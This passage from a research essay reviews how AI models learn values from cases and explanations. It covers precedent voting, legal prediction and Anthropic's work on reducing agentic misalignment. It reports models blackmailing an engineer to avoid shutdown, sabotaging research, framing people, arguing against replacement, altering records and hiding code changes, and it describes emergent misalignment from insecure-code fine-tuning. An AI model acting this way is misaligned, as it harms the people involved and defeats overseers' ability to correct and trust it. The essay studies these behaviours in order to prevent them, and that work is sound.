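After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdicts, which could differ from the vote. This let Chen and Zhang compare binding precedents with precedents that people only read as examples. In the four groups where the method helped, the participants' own verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. So the same people did better on the same cases when the program counted their precedents than when they decided for themselves.

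This result also suggests that, in the second step, participants did not all choose precedents to fit the verdict they wanted. They could see how each past case had been decided, so someone who wanted to remove a comment could have marked only the removals as precedents. If everyone had done that, the vote would have matched their own verdicts and been no more accurate.

In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed. People who had read the precedents and then decided freely were 20 points more accurate than people who used the guidelines, while the binding vote brought no significant gain. A developer would have to test whether precedents or guidelines work better for a given community. Chen and Zhang could not compare the two for the language model because the precedents would not all fit in its prompt. Current models can take much longer prompts, so a researcher could run the test now.

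Chen and Zhang's detailed results show no consistent relationship between the number of cases retrieved and accuracy, although their abstract describes larger searches as beneficial. To estimate the effect, they recalculated each vote as if the program had retrieved only one, three, five or ten cases. In some groups accuracy leveled off at three or five, while in r/Games it was still rising at ten. Very small searches were unreliable because sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the correct outcome, so no choice of precedents could have produced it.

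### Building a case base from scratch

Reddit's moderators had already made thousands of decisions, but nobody has decided most of the questions that people put to AI systems. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build a case base for such questions, using legal advice as their example:

1. Researchers collect *seed cases*, which are questions a user might ask. Feng and colleagues gathered 33, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy.
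2. Experts discuss which kind of response would be appropriate and what that depends on. The options include a refusal, general advice, a specific answer and a follow-up question. For the game company, the experts wanted to know where it operates, whether any players are minors and what data its advertisers collect.
3. A language model rewrites the seed case along one of these dimensions. In three sample variants, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect it and share it with the company.
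4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be. They can also edit variants that make no sense.

Feng and colleagues carried out the first two steps, holding six workshops with 20 legal experts, and show sample output from the third. For the fourth, they describe the rating questions and the editing task but report no results. Caputo notes that when he was writing, nobody had used the approach to train or align a language model, although the team intended to.

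The third step could produce pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, but the sample variants don't quite do this because they also narrow the owner's question. The original asks an open question about legal strategy, while all three variants ask specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. If people wanted a more detailed answer to a variant than to the original, the narrower question might be the reason, rather than the intended change. Somebody would need to check that each rewrite changes only the intended detail.

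Unlike HYPO's dimensions, some of the experts' dimensions also have no direction. More disclosures always weaken a trade secret claim, but the places where a company might operate have no order from favoring a refusal to favoring an answer. A system could use location to distinguish two cases, but not to argue that the verdict in one applies a fortiori to the other.

### What the record leaves out

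Chen and Zhang compare marking a case as applicable or not to how courts adopt or distinguish precedents. A court would also explain its choice, but Chen and Zhang left out explanations because writing an argument for every case takes a lot of work. They point out that a list of precedents already makes a decision easier to audit. If two nurses disagree about disclosing a diagnosis, for example, each can see which past cases the other relied on.

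But the list doesn't show what the nurses thought those cases had in common with the new one. Suppose a nurse marks the paramedic's case as a precedent for telling a co-worker who is giving first aid, but not for telling the manager. She may have excluded the manager because he isn't treating anyone or because he could fire the employee. Without knowing her reason, the next nurse has to compare the cases again and may reach a different conclusion.

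A search by text similarity can also miss the best precedent before anyone compares cases. A manager's request about an unconscious employee shares most of its words with a manager's ordinary request. If ordinary requests fill all 15 places, even a careful reader cannot select the paramedic's case, because it never appears.

Lawyers reduce this risk by searching indexes that experts have organized around legally important features. Chen and Zhang used embeddings because online communities have no such indexes. Language models could now help build indexes for these communities, and ProEthica's results with structured cases suggest that this would be worthwhile.

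Even when given the right precedent, a model may not recognize which differences between cases matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) reports that models did well at surface comparisons of cases but scored only 11% to 34% when they had to combine several steps to identify the significant distinctions. Newer models may do better, but GPT-4 Turbo, which Chen and Zhang used for marking, was older than most of the models in that test.

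The vote also treats every past decision as correct and equally authoritative. In law, a precedent's authority depends on which court decided it and when, and courts can overrule earlier decisions. Under the vote, a removal that the moderators later regretted would keep counting until somebody deleted it from the case base.

### Do precedents change a model's verdict?

In case law grounding, the precedents affect the verdict by design, because the program counts them. A model that reads precedents and then decides freely could ignore them, and results from legal experiments conflict on whether it does.

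Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier experiment responded much as GPT-4o did.

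*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found that precedents had much less effect on models. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The scenarios set a legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances. People balanced the two, while models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Providing precedents or requiring reasons influenced people but had little effect on the models.

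The two results may be compatible. Posner and Saran varied whether a decision agreed with precedent, so precedent was a large part of the law that GPT-4o had to apply. Katz and Zamir's models already had a rule or an instruction to follow, and precedents may have little influence when that rule or instruction seems to settle the question. Both studies found the models more rigid than judges.

If that explanation is right, adding cases may not be enough to correct a principle. Suppose a constitution tells a model never to disclose a diagnosis, and a developer adds the paramedic's case to show that the rule has exceptions. The model might read the case and still refuse. Rigidity can be hard to notice because it looks like consistency, and Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied less than people's. *AI and the Law*, Katz's summary of his research, proposes evaluating AI's legal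 decisions for sensitivity as well as accuracy, consistency, bias and persuasiveness.

### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) report more encouraging results from an experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. They gave seven models the facts of 13 cases about freedom of assembly and asked them to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and to write out the reasons.

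The experiment had six versions, which gave the models different legal material. Four retrieved passages from the Court's guide to its case law, either by text similarity and keywords or through a map of the legal doctrine. The map links each question the Court asks, such as whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, to the cases that help answer it. In the last version, GPT-5 first combined both kinds of material into an outline of the questions likely to decide the case and the precedents on each, without suggesting answers.

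| Legal material | Correct predictions, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Outline of the legal test | 75% |
| Passages found by text similarity and keywords | 80% |
| Material from the map of doctrine | 87% |
| Both kinds, side by side | 90% |
| Both kinds, combined by GPT-5 | 96% |

Telling the models which questions to ask made no significant difference on its own. They improved when they also saw how the Court had answered those questions in earlier cases.

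The effect of text retrieval varied by model, which the averages don't show. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 77% to 100%, but GPT-5 with extensive reasoning fell from about 11 correct cases out of 13 to about seven. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved passages make up for weak reasoning but add little to strong reasoning and sometimes harm it. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that helps one model will help a better one.

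The models' reasons also became more like the Court's. On a scale from 0 to 1, based mostly on ratings by other language models, the average score for the written decisions rose from 0.64 with no legal material to 0.78 in the last version. The largest gains were for citing precedents and sources, partly because the models now had sources to cite. Better-written reasons were only a weak sign that a prediction was correct, and text retrieval weakened the connection further, so a well-cited explanation is not enough reason to trust the verdict.

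Thirteen cases about one right is a small sample. The judgments may also have been in some models' training data, so Engel and colleagues included two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the Court decided any of the cases. Both improved with retrieval. But the guide they used dates from 2025 and may mention some of the test cases, and GPT-5, which prepared the outlines, has more recent training data that may include some of the judgments. The last version's near-perfect score probably overstates how well it would do on new cases.

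### Rules and cases together

Chen and Zhang compared rules with cases, but courts use both. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) argues that AI developers should too. He starts from Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, or an ambulance that comes for someone having a heart attack. Adding definitions only creates more words to interpret. Courts instead decide such cases one at a time, and each decision limits what "vehicle" can mean in the next one.

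A constitution for an AI system has the same problem, and its wording is usually vaguer. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model does the annotators' job of comparing answers, following written principles. If the principle is to do whatever is good for humanity, the model will rely on its earlier training to interpret that phrase. Caputo would add decided cases that show what people meant by the principle.

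A learner also needs principles to interpret cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a practice makes sense only in light of the value it serves. Some people show piety by covering their heads during prayer and others by uncovering them. A learner who sees both examples without knowing about piety will find them contradictory. Even Sunstein, who puts cases before principles, concedes that reasoning by analogy can't by itself determine which similarities between cases are relevant, and Arras said much the same of casuistry.

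Caputo proposes adding cases to the approach of an earlier project, in which Anthropic asked about a thousand people for principles and kept those that a majority supported. When someone supports a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate situations where the principle might apply, and the person would say which applications match what they meant. People could also explain their answers, which would supply some of the reasons that case law grounding leaves out. Researchers could then look for incompletely theorized agreements, like the National Commission's, among people who support different principles. For conflicts between principles, Caputo would add higher-level principles, including protection for minorities.

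Caputo's central argument seems right. The results from the European Court of Human Rights offer some support, since the models did best with an outline that combined the structure of the law with past cases, and the legal test alone barely helped. But that material came from decades of reasoned judgments by a single court. It is hard to know whether short verdicts from members of the public would work as well, and Caputo acknowledges that nobody has tested his proposal.

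His criticism of expert-chosen dimensions is less convincing. He argues that letting experts decide how the cases in a repository should vary excludes other people's views of what matters. He would have a language model vary the cases more freely, but the model would then choose which features to change, and its choices are harder to inspect than the experts' list. Asking a wider range of people what matters would include those views and still produce a list that others can criticize. Caputo has since begun working with the team behind the repositories, so the two approaches may converge.

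Generating the cases could also be harder than it sounds. As Caputo points out, a language model tends to produce likely text, so when asked to illustrate a principle it may mostly offer typical examples. For the park rule, it would then list many cars and motorcycles, which nobody disagrees about, and perhaps no ambulance.

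## Training on decisions with and without reasons

Developers can also put reasons into the training data, so that a model learns from explained decisions instead of looking them up. Možina and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving a rule-learning program an expert's reasons for seven welfare cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, which compared training Anthropic's Claude models on examples of good conduct with training them on examples that also discussed the ethics behind it.

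The research was a response to *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. In one fictional test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work.

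### The same choice with more discussion

The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, its average misconduct rate was 22%.

The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They generated responses, used a language model to remove those in which the AI took the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the tests.

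For the next version, the researchers added instructions when generating the responses. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, reject deception and leave final decisions to humans. They then trained Sonnet 4 on only the dilemmas and responses, without the instruction. These responses discussed ethics and values at greater length, and Sonnet 4's misconduct rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

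### Giving advice instead of facing the dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without improving much else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

In one example, the user designs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defense that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, but attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because the decision should involve operations staff, executives and possibly regulators. It suggests finding out why an earlier automatic response cut off power to 47,000 customers, and letting the system act alone only when the action is easy to reverse.

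Claude itself produced the dataset, roughly as follows:

1. It drafts a difficult request related to one section of Anthropic's constitution.
2. It revises the request to make it more realistic.
3. It writes a response, under an instruction that includes the relevant part of the constitution.
4. A new instance of Claude rereads the whole exchange alongside that section and rewrites the response to fit it better.

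The advice dataset had only 3 million tokens (word fragments), but it worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good choices | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good choices with more ethical discussion | About 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | About 1% |
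| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without revising the requests | 2% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The advice-trained model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for many kinds of misconduct. It misbehaved less overall than models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. As with the welfare networks, a good score on familiar cases was weak evidence of what the model had learned.

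Even the broader assessment covers a limited set of situations. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog used new simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

### Was it the reasons?

Every response in both datasets avoided the unethical option, so the comparison shows that something besides the choice in an example matters, but it doesn't show that the reasons made the difference.

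The responses in the less effective dataset did include some reasons. In a published sample, an AI that inspects ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system but refuses because sabotage "would compromise my integrity." In the matching sample from the better dataset, the AI lists the rules that falsifying records would break, calls the company's way of judging it unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. So the experiment compared a little ethical discussion with a lot, and the responses also differed in how open the AI was and in what it proposed to do next.

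The result for the final rewrite supports the same view. Misconduct was 19% without the rewrite, even though responses written under an instruction that quotes the constitution presumably gave reasons already. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the advice or both. I think the safest conclusion is that good explanations help, but merely including one may not.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a cleaner test on a small model. They trained it on math answers that put the final result in a box, and then counted how often it boxed its answers to other kinds of questions.

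| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside math |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The policy statement worked best, but a sentence unrelated to boxes produced most of the effect. Other irrelevant sentences gave lower rates, down to 21.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Without the unrelated sentence as a control, a researcher would probably have credited the whole increase to the stated policy.

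They also tested richer explanations by training models on advice that explained why animal suffering matters. These models showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on similar recommendations with ordinary practical reasons. The same approach also strengthened an unwanted trait when a model trained on responses that explained why its continued operation was valuable argued more strongly against being replaced.

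Reasons in other kinds of text may not help as much. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three models. One was trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose well, including why they rejected the alternative. Another was trained on documents about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither set. After further training in reasoning, the three models did not differ significantly on average when tested as agents.

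Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. In one experiment, training on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's documents had different content from OpenAI's, and Anthropic followed them with general chat training, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

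### Stated reasons and actual causes

The explanations in Anthropic's advice data were part of the answer shown to the user. The researchers turned off extended thinking, the separate text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Training therefore taught Sonnet 4 to write certain explanations along with certain choices, and its later good behavior doesn't show that the explanations caused the choices.

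In one transcript of the blackmail test after the advice training, the model considers five options and rejects blackmail as "manipulative and unethical." This is encouraging, but a model that had separately learned to write such passages and to avoid anything that looks like blackmail would give answers that look the same in this test.

The boxing experiment offers some evidence that stated reasons can influence what a model writes next. Inserting the policy sentence at the start of an answer made the model more likely to box the result. A similar test for ethical reasons would change the explanation partway through and check whether the choice changed too.

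Researchers can also change details that shouldn't matter. Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so at least part of the model's good behavior depended on something other than ethics. If the advice-trained model behaved equally well under any name, that would be better evidence than a well-written explanation.

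### Emergent misalignment

Generalizing from narrow examples can also go badly wrong. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The training examples included no such behavior, but they were consistent with the rule "be malicious" as well as the rule "write insecure code."

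A control experiment kept the code identical but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version behaved normally in the standard tests. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the stated purpose. The purpose seems to have worked somewhat like a court's reason, by making the malicious interpretation of the same act less likely.

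It did not rule out that interpretation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked such models the usual test questions but added wording that resembled the training data. They did the same with models trained on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
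|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% for one question about a fishing trip |

The effect varies by model. GPT-4o trained on insecure code that users had requested gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even when the question mentioned teaching. But the results from mixtures are a concern for learning values from examples, since most training sets contain some bad examples among many good ones. The good examples may teach a model when to behave well without removing what it learned from the bad ones.

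Examples don't need to be obviously malicious to cause misalignment either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too.

One explanation is that models learn many characters, or *personas*, from their original training text, and fine-tuning can strengthen a bad one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger. Artificially changing a single feature made up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, and could bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal.

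The explanation may not cover every case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a study in which training on insecure code strengthened the bad persona when researchers trained a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model on the same code. It also mentions a paper arguing that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than reported.

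### Predicting how a value will generalize

If fine-tuning strengthens features that a model already has, developers might be able to predict its effects by examining the model's internal activations first. One tool for this is a *persona vector*, the difference between the model's average activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that show its opposite. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a proposal to compare training data with such vectors and flag suspicious datasets before training.

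In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on values from Anthropic's constitution. They fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, using either preference pairs or demonstrations. They then measured how each model's support for 66 values changed, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions.

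The score measures the change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a model acts on honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training on kindness raises this to 70%, the score is 0.25, because the model gained 10 of the 40 percentage points it could have gained. If training lowers it to 45%, the score is −0.25, because the model lost 15 of the 60 points it could have lost.

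The researchers then checked whether similar values produced similar effects, using several measures of similarity. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted similarity between their effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on internal activations reached about 0.45. The maximum for any method that treats similarity as mutual was 0.89, so most of the gap from a perfect correlation isn't due to one-way effects, such as kindness strengthening honesty but not the reverse.

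A correlation of 0.45 can help a developer decide which side effects to test for, but it is too low to replace the tests. The result for written descriptions also matters for lists of values and factors, because two principles can look closely related in writing and still have little effect on each other in training.

Liu and colleagues also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values. When the values in a set had more similar persona vectors, the trained model was more likely to keep following them after an inserted message contradicted them (a correlation of 0.43). This suggests that conflicts between values matter during training as well as in particular cases. But similar vectors show only that values tend to go together in a model, and a developer would still need to ask people whether they should go together.

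### Training explanations and legal reasons

A written explanation in training data works partly like a legal reason, because it makes some generalizations more likely than others. However, ordinary fine-tuning does not check the explanation against other examples.

Suppose in one example the nurse tells the paramedic the diagnosis because the man's health depends on it, and in another she refuses to tell a co-worker giving first aid because the man has not agreed. Under Horty's reason model, a court could rule against telling the co-worker only by overruling the paramedic's case. But fine-tuning makes both responses more likely, and the model may learn to give whichever explanation suits the answer. Anthropic's final rewrite compares each response with a section of the constitution, but not with the other responses.

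A legal reason also binds later courts until a court with enough authority overrules it, but a model can lose what it learned from an explanation without anyone deciding that it should. de la Fuente and Conmy took a model that Li and colleagues had trained on explained responses, which had made it less likely to commit murder or steal data in simulated tests, and trained it further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement. A version that had first been trained on documents about the intended values lost 39%. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures could change, but the difference is large.

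This also makes a model's sincerity matter more than a judge's. A judge may have decided for the nurse out of sympathy, but if her opinion relies on urgency, later courts have to address urgency and can hold her successors to it. A model's explanation doesn't bind it in the next conversation unless the developer stores the explanation and checks later answers against it.
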